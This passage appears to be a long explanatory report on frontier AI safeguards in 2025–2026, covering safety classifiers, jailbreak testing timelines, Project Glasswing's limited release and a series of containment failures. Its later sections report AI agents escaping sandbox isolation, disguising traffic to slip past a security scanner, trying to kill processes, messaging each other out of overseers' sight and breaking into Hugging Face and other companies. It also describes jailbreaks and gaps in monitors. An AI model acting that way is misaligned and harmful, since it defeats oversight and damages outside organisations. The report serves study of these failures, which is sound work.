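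The classifier raised some false flags when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no error rates for real traffic.

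### Changing the policy without retraining

A traditional classifier has to be retrained on new examples when a policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about them and labels the content. Anyone running it can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI developed the method for its own products, where it often starts a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

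The more convenient approach is somewhat less accurate, and OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 46.3% of test items correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for the company's internal tool. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an item counted only if the model applied several policies to it at once and got every one right. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

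Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, the internal tool and similar safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. The company reduces both by using small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model examines. In some cases it lets the answer appear while the check is still running, so a user may see part of a harmful answer before the service stops it.

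A model of this kind is most useful against a new form of abuse, before anyone has had time to collect examples. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of teen-safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI didn't have to release a new version of the model, which had been public for almost five months. But the policies protect teenagers only in services whose operators choose to use them. Training a dedicated classifier still makes sense for a serious and lasting danger, such as biological weapons.

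### How long outside testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that developers and testers had disclosed in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and evaluation reports. An AI model did much of the research, and the blogger advises readers to check the originals. The list also leaves out launches for which nobody disclosed a time.

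| Model | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
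| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Only GPT-5 comes close to that length of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

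Most of these testers were studying what the model could do or how it behaved, which is a separate job from attacking the classifiers. Three working days is very little time for such an attack. It gives one person about 24 hours, and testers needed 30 to find the weakness in Anthropic's final system. A team can work in parallel, but the schedule must also leave time for the developer to repair a flaw and for testers to check the repair.

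OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could confirm that the model's final cybersecurity safeguards worked. In pre-release testing, the institute had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from checking the final safeguards. OpenAI said they blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside testing.

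Longer collaborations with outside testers have worked better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of its classifiers, unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. Testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak exposed a flaw so general that the company restructured its safeguards. The testers also built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak.

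This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting each discovery as a success for the partnership. But a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own product, and the findings show that government testers could break safeguards that were already protecting the public.

Such access depends on the developer's goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

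For Astra, OpenAI had four private organisations attack the safeguards and told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The company's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing time on A100-class chips, the equivalent of just over eight days on 1,000 chips. Staff could see the model's reasoning and the internal policies, so they had more information than an ordinary attacker. A developer with enough chips can therefore do a lot of testing in a short time, but outsiders have to rely on its account of the results.

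### What release-day tests predict

Tests on real traffic are a fairly good guide to how many people a classifier will inconvenience at first. A month of shadow running covers the questions users actually ask, whereas artificial prompts miss changes such as a sudden interest in nuclear news. Developers may also start with strict settings. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them later.

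SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured this effect. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so a detection rate alone is a poor measure of a safeguard. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the classifiers' blocks, so they can't show which caused the change.

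Tests can also show whether safeguards protect against known attacks. OpenAI ran earlier jailbreaks against Astra and found no significant decline in protection. A developer can repeat such tests after every update, and passing them means an attacker can't simply copy an old method.

They are much less informative about new attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers against cyberattacks and sent high-risk requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reported that someone had bypassed the restriction almost immediately. Anthropic suspended the model for all users after the US government raised concerns about a jailbreak, although, according to ITPro, the company described it as only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

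Both descriptions could be accurate, because people use "jailbreak" for anything from one forbidden answer to a method that works every time. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it published a list of the harms that the classifiers are and aren't meant to block, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity. A shared scale would help people tell whether a bypass found after launch contradicts the earlier tests or falls outside what they covered.

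Part of the difficulty is the number of people trying to get past the classifier. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1 in 100 comes from someone attacking the classifier. In 20 days, the public would make about as many attempts as the 198,000 made on Anthropic's final system. Most of these attackers would be less skilled than paid testers, but they can share what works and keep trying after launch day.

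A clean test result is therefore best treated as an estimate of how much effort an attack took with the methods of the time. The figures of six hours for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and 30 hours for Anthropic's weapons classifiers are useful, although the targets and testers differed too much for a direct comparison. Neither figure predicts how long the next attack will take, especially now that testers can automate part of the search.

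## Can defenders get a model first while safeguards for everyone else are built?

Defenders can get a model a few months before everyone else, while safeguards are built, if the developer keeps it on its own servers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to find and fix flaws in their own code. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a successor to the public with the most dangerous skills blocked. The organisations with early access found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

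### How a head start works

Software security already depends on giving defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company that makes the software and gives it about 90 days to release a patch before publishing the details. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the company can patch it before attackers find it, and users have time to install the patch before someone uses it to work out an attack. AI weakens all three conditions. A capable model can find the same flaw for anyone who asks, and the time it takes to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

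A limited release gives defenders a head start in using the model to find software flaws. The developer picks organisations whose software many others rely on, and they search their code for flaws and patch them. Meanwhile, the developer builds classifiers and other protections for a public version. It could end the limited release on a fixed date, when users have installed the patches, or when the protections are ready. Anthropic chose to wait for the protections, so its timetable depended more on its own engineering than on the defenders' progress.

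In 2025, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, made a broader case for using such periods. The first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal on it, but costs then fall and others catch up, including some who publish their models' weights. She argues that trying to stop this spread permanently would require very intrusive controls and would probably fail. But society has some warning, because a capability first appears before it is widely available. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. They could patch software to protect against cyberattacks, and improve the screening of DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks to protect against biological weapons.

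Toner's buffer depends on how far behind the other developers are. If the leader releases its model to everyone at once without effective safeguards, attackers can use it immediately. A limited release preserves the buffer until the developer opens the model up, a rival releases something comparable, or someone leaks access. If a developer holds a model back for twelve months and a rival is eight months behind, the last four months of delay help defenders very little.

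### Claude Mythos, from internal use to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
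| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's system card attributes the limited release to these findings and says the company's scaling policy did not require it. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI had a general worry about what its model might do, while Anthropic worried specifically that anyone with a credit card could obtain attacks on almost all the world's software.

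The limited release, Project Glasswing, began with large technology and security companies, including Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*.

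Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. The company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. Mozilla, however, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Landolt and colleagues put that at roughly ten times the number found with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

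The company that sells the model reported the 10,000 figure, which is a count of flaws found, but only installed patches protect anyone. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, according to the industry figure that Landolt and colleagues use, and Fable 5 was released 63 days after Glasswing started. At that pace, partners would by then have just fixed the flaws they found on the first day. Organisations that joined in June had at most a week before the release.

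Anthropic used the same period to build safeguards. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's April plan to try them first on a model from its less dangerous Opus line. Participants in a later public contest had attacked similar protections on Claude Opus 4.8 about 100,000 times by 5 June. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards.

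On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. The work on safeguards was presumably almost finished on 2 June, but Anthropic's partners could not have planned around that day's statement.

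Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5, which is for selected partners, has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 adds classifiers that flag requests involving hacking, biology and a few other subjects, and it normally passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 built a working attack in 88.4% of trials on known Firefox flaws, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In another set of hacking tasks, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 steps, so an attacker may get some help before the block.

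The UK AI Security Institute had only a short time with Fable 5's final safeguards and was still testing them when the model was released. Within a few hours, its testers could get the model to answer single questions about attacks, and after about two more days they sometimes got it to carry out several steps. They could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous work by leading experts, so these results were close to the limit of what it had predicted.

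### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls, which governments more often apply to goods and technology crossing a border.

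According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled models for bypasses this narrow, no leading developer could release anything.

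Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found the bypass and used it to identify several flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

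Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding and debugging. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

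Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its model back on sale. But if it is accurate, the new classifier added little protection. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same code in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards stop the request, the user gets much the same help. The classifier may still have been worth adding if doing so persuaded the government to lift the order, but it inconvenienced programmers doing harmless work.

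The order also hurt the people the limited release was meant to help. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the first approved group of US organisations lost it for longer. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so partners could presumably go back to that older model.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer or government should act. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published when it restored Fable 5 rates each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The Amazon method would score low on at least the first two. If a shared scale had existed, the government could have consulted it before acting, but a scale drafted by the companies it applies to needs outside review.

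### GPT-6 Astra and trusted access

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. It paused parts of the work in August 2026 to strengthen the safeguards, rated the model Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September and began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while vetted "alpha testers" were to get the model's full abilities.

| | Claude Mythos and Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
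|---|---|---|
| Main use of the delay | Partners' search for flaws, and work on safeguards | Work on safeguards |
| Selected users' lead over the public | Nine weeks, with Mythos Preview | OpenAI announced their access two days before release began |
| Public version | Flagged requests go to a weaker model | Refuses advanced hacking requests |
| Fuller access afterwards | Vetted organisations | Vetted testers |

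Both companies now sell one model at two levels of access, but they took different risks when releasing it. Anthropic's partners had access for weeks before a public version existed, so some patches would have helped even if Fable 5's classifiers had failed on the first day. OpenAI relied more on its classifiers because its public release came so soon after its announcement about vetted testers.

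Trusted access programmes have since become routine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 6 October that security professionals could apply for three levels of access with less blocking, and that Glasswing's members would move into one of them. By November the company had a similar programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest unrestricted model as open only to organisations in these programmes, so the limited release of full abilities that began in April continues. The public gets the same model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

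Vetted access also requires monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps the conversations of Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse. Some organisations have contracts under which it keeps nothing, and a security team may have good reason not to want an outside company to hold a list of its unpatched flaws. Anthropic is developing a system that checks conversations while leaving them on the customer's machines.

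### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

Landolt and colleagues used a game with three players to try to work out how long a head start should last. A developer moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of weeks in which only the defender has the new model. If *W* is zero, the developer releases the model to both sides at once. It can also withhold the model from both, which the researchers call an embargo.

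The defender and an attacker then race over one to three software flaws for 48 one-week rounds. In every round, each side takes one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Sending out a patch always succeeds, and every other step succeeds with a probability κ that depends on which model that side has.

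Once an attack is ready, the attacker can use it every week. Each use does damage equal to the share of machines still unpatched. That share falls by about 11 percentage points a week after the patch goes out, so full protection takes nine weeks regardless of which model the defender has.

The researchers solve the race backwards, from the best moves in the last week to the best moves in the first. The attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, so the race has a single value under best play. The developer then picks the window with the highest payoff:

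payoff = defender's welfare − *c* × *W*

Here *c* is the developer's loss from each week of delay. The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage, minus a small penalty for each action.

The most important result is that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers, but gain almost nothing when both sides improve together. This follows from the paper's estimates of κ, the probability that a step succeeds in a given week. Each step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw. The table leaves out the attacker's route through the patch.

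| Who has which model | Attack ready after | Patch sent out after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender one and a half weeks ahead. An early attacker also benefits because users install patches no faster than before.

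The full game shows the same pattern. Its losses are measured in units where 1 equals one week of attacks on a single unpatched flaw. As both sides move together from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's total loss barely changes, from 13.8 to 13.2. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays with Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5 and the frequency to 0.26.

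The researchers say the attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps to complete, which is only part of the explanation. With their estimates for GPT-4o, the defender sends out a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker needs 39. The attacker finishes first only with Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, because the researchers estimate that attack skills improve faster than patching skills. The warning about giving both sides the same model therefore depends a good deal on these estimates, which are the weakest part of the paper.

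Only one important number, how fast patches spread, comes from data on real organisations. The researchers estimated the success rates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and a coordinator combines them. The five experts were all the language model GPT-5.1, playing roles such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each read the same test results and system cards and estimated how often a model would complete each step in a week.

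To allow for uncertainty, the researchers drew 150 sets of rates from the spread of the panel's answers and solved the game for each. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the models, and in 95% for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These percentages can suggest more certainty than the panel supports, because one model played all five roles. The roles share its training and blind spots, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Earlier studies found that groups of language models can come close to human accuracy in forecasting, but forecasters can check their answers against events, and nobody has measured how often an attacker with Mythos Preview completes one of these steps in a week.

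A better tool for the defender alone should help the defender even if the estimates are imprecise, because in this race one side's loss is the other's gain. But the game assumes that a developer can tell defenders from attackers and that nothing leaks. The size of the benefit and the length of the window do depend on the estimates, and these results are fragile. With one flaw, the best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks, and with two it is 24. Glasswing's partners had more than 10,000 flaws. The researchers also had no data on how much a developer loses by delaying, so they tried a range of values and took their main one from the part where the choice of window was not obvious. They say the game supports a strategy, not an exact number of days.

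It also leaves out safeguards, which the researchers list as future work. Yet safeguards change the answer. If Fable 5's classifiers reliably send an attacker's requests to Opus 4.8, the attacker stays a generation behind even after general release, and most other users no longer have to wait. A good classifier can keep defenders ahead for as long as it works and no rival catches up. If somebody breaks it, defenders lose that lead without warning and have only the patches they have made by then.

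In the game, the success rates for writing and testing patches affected attacks and the defender's losses more than any other success rates did. Patching also limited Anthropic's partners, so spending money on people who check and repair code may improve safety more than a few extra weeks of exclusive access would.

### Objections to giving defenders a head start

Each organisation given early access to a model adds to the risk that an attacker will get in too. The news aggregator Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* lists a report that unauthorised people had used Mythos, though this is thin evidence that they did. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A stolen login does less harm than stolen weights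 because the developer can notice strange use and shut the account, but the intruder will still know about any flaws they have already found.

Fear of leaks is a reason to keep the group small, but a small group leaves out most defenders. Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. Anthropic says it chose members whose software others depend on. When Microsoft or the maintainers of an open-source library fix a flaw, a small hospital gets the patch without using the model itself. But if the hospital doesn't install the patch quickly, it may be worse off, because the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The hospital also gets no help with programs written only for it.

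Fable 5 does not fill this gap well, because its classifiers are designed to block many requests that could be either defensive or offensive, such as searching for flaws. Anthropic directs people who do such work to its verification programme and to Opus 4.8. A firm with a security team can apply to the programme, but the maintainer of a small project may lack the time or paperwork.

The developer also gains power by choosing who goes first. Glasswing's first members included some of the richest companies in the world, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are investors in Anthropic. thezvi points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the attacks itself. Sceptics also suspect marketing, because calling a product too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article that mentions this suspicion, still calls the release in two versions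 reasonable. Mozilla's repairs and the British institute's tests are good evidence that the abilities were real, but the complaint about who chooses remains. Published admission criteria, an outside body to hear appeals, and a rule against members using the model against a competitor's systems without permission would help.

Letting a government make the choice doesn't automatically solve the problem. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants an open process, set out in law and based on technical facts. It says the June order gave no reasons and took effect immediately.

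Another objection is that rivals will close the gap anyway. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical only three months later. This suggests that a head start of a year would have been unrealistic, although the two companies measure danger differently, so the models may not have been equal. Toner's argument already allows for this, because if everyone will have the capability soon, defenders have more reason to use the months before then. The objection is stronger against a long delay than against a short one, and strongest where a comparable open-weight model is close, because attackers will be able to use that model without a classifier blocking them.

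The most fundamental objection comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, which argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. While the public waits, the company can use its best model to build the next one. If that model has hidden aims, or serves only a few people, the decisive mistake may happen inside the company long before any release. Meanwhile, voters, officials and outside researchers form their views from weaker models. The author thinks a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, and would have released Mythos soon after training.

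The same author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release might speed up AI research at less careful companies. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. The author considers the risk of it causing a global catastrophe quite low. That could be true even if the risk of many costly break-ins was high, and reducing the risk of break-ins could be enough to justify a few months' delay.

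Secrecy is also a matter of degree. On the day Glasswing began, Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't making generally available. People who couldn't use the model could therefore read what it did in tests. But staff had already been using it for six weeks, and the public knew far less about that period. A developer could answer much of this objection without helping attackers by publishing test results when internal use begins and giving independent researchers access at the same time as the first corporate partners.

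## Which safeguards are needed before a model is released at all?

A developer needs at least four safeguards before a dangerous model has any outside users: security for its weights, isolation from other people's computers, monitoring of what it does, and someone with the authority to stop it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The best-documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that safeguards must be ready by release day would not have applied to it.

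### Why release can be the wrong deadline

Early frontier safety frameworks focused on testing a model before the public could use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model that is still on its developer's computers can harm people who never use it. Criminals or spies could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model in secret. The model could also pursue a goal nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to an outside machine, and this could begin during training.

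A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop staff from misusing it by shutting off internal access. But someone can steal the weights as long as the developer keeps them, so security has to be in place before training produces a dangerous model, even if nobody ever uses that model.

METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models their safeguards couldn't handle. It said they should at least test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also wanted companies to publish their rules for unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers, since outsiders can't object to a risk they don't know about. METR still thought tests before release were necessary, and had run such tests itself.

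METR described no actual incident when it made its argument in January 2025. Events since then support its concern about models going beyond their instructions inside companies much better than the rest of its argument. Models have done this repeatedly, while none of the 2026 incidents described below involved a thief or a malicious employee. However, companies might fail to detect such cases or choose not to report them.

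A company may never release its most capable model. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use it only internally. This "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on a broader index was equivalent to only about a month of progress. Even so, a company's staff can spend months working with a model that no release rule covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases".

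METR had also warned about such models a few months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that they "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

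### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused an internal model built for long tasks after several failures of this kind, and it cites the pause in support of iterative deployment. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way round it. In one case, staff told it to post its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, so the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the controls isolating it and then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

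In another case, a security scanner blocked the model. The model then disguised what it was sending and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The missing safeguard was a monitor that followed the whole task and could pause it. OpenAI added one before it restored limited access, several weeks before its account of 20 July 2026. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks.

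OpenAI tested the new protections by replaying a small set of the earlier failures. They caught considerably more than before, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on one machine, and it failed only because the command timed out. The shutdown may have done little harm on that machine, but the timeout should not count as evidence that the monitor works.

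In the same account, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. On the day it published the account, it worked out that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Its claim could still be true, because those agents were running in a test environment, outside the internal deployment the account described. But a company that monitors one part of its research well is still exposed in the others.

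### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The intrusion came at the end of two months of smaller failures. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to get out of its isolation to finish an impossible training task, and failed | |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service | |
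| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took control of the shared service | Staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Their activity made the service crash | Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' access and began repairs |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
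| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI noticed, told Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. This was sensible, because a test with the classifiers on would have measured them as well as the models. But a developer testing for dangerous abilities this way can't rely on the safeguards it is building for customers, so the test environment needs its own.

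The isolation failed because many agents shared one internal service, which gave them a way out. OpenAI had no second barrier in case the first failed. By late June it also lacked a clear rule about when to stop. The monitoring tool had raised an alert, and staff had traced the activity to an evaluation, but the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered.

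OpenAI achieved containment on 20 July, 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and 23 days after an alert that staff investigated and dismissed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed the weaknesses OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another within a day of the restart. Some of these agents had been in training while the message system was open, so they may have learned to look for weaknesses. If so, the failure in May changed the model, and repairing the network could not undo that change. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

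OpenAI's wider plan, published on 26 August, includes tighter network controls across all its research, regular automated attacks on its own defences, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, alignment audits, and a central incident team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A developer therefore can't assume that only unusually large models need such protection.

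METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So the account of May and June, when OpenAI could have stopped the agents most easily, depends mainly on OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. The account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

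### The same failure at other companies

Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, three rivals reported break-ins by their own models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which draws on the Associated Press, lists them. On 30 July Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company while Irregular, a security firm, was testing it, because an incorrect setting had given the model internet access. On 18 September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked questions.

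Isolation was again missing, and so was monitoring good enough to notice that it had failed. KTVU doesn't say when the three companies repaired their tests. Anthropic found its incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. thezvi cites this against what he takes to be an argument in Anthropic's risk report, that the company would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving because it runs automated checks on their stored transcripts. If Anthropic overlooked intrusions its models made no special effort to hide, it has less reason to expect to catch a model that does try to hide them.

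This kind of failure is hard to find in advance because it can take a very large number of runs to produce one. If each of Claude's three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a trial of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 98% chance of showing no break-ins. The true rate depends on how many of the runs had internet access and what the model was trying to do, but companies now run so many tests that even a rate this low produces incidents.

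A second barrier would help a great deal if it failed for different reasons from the first. One that stopped 99 out of 100 such attempts would reduce the expected number of break-ins from three to 0.03. If a single wrong setting can open both barriers, the second adds almost no protection. OpenAI's technical report likewise says that measures for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack have to be independent of one another.

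### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

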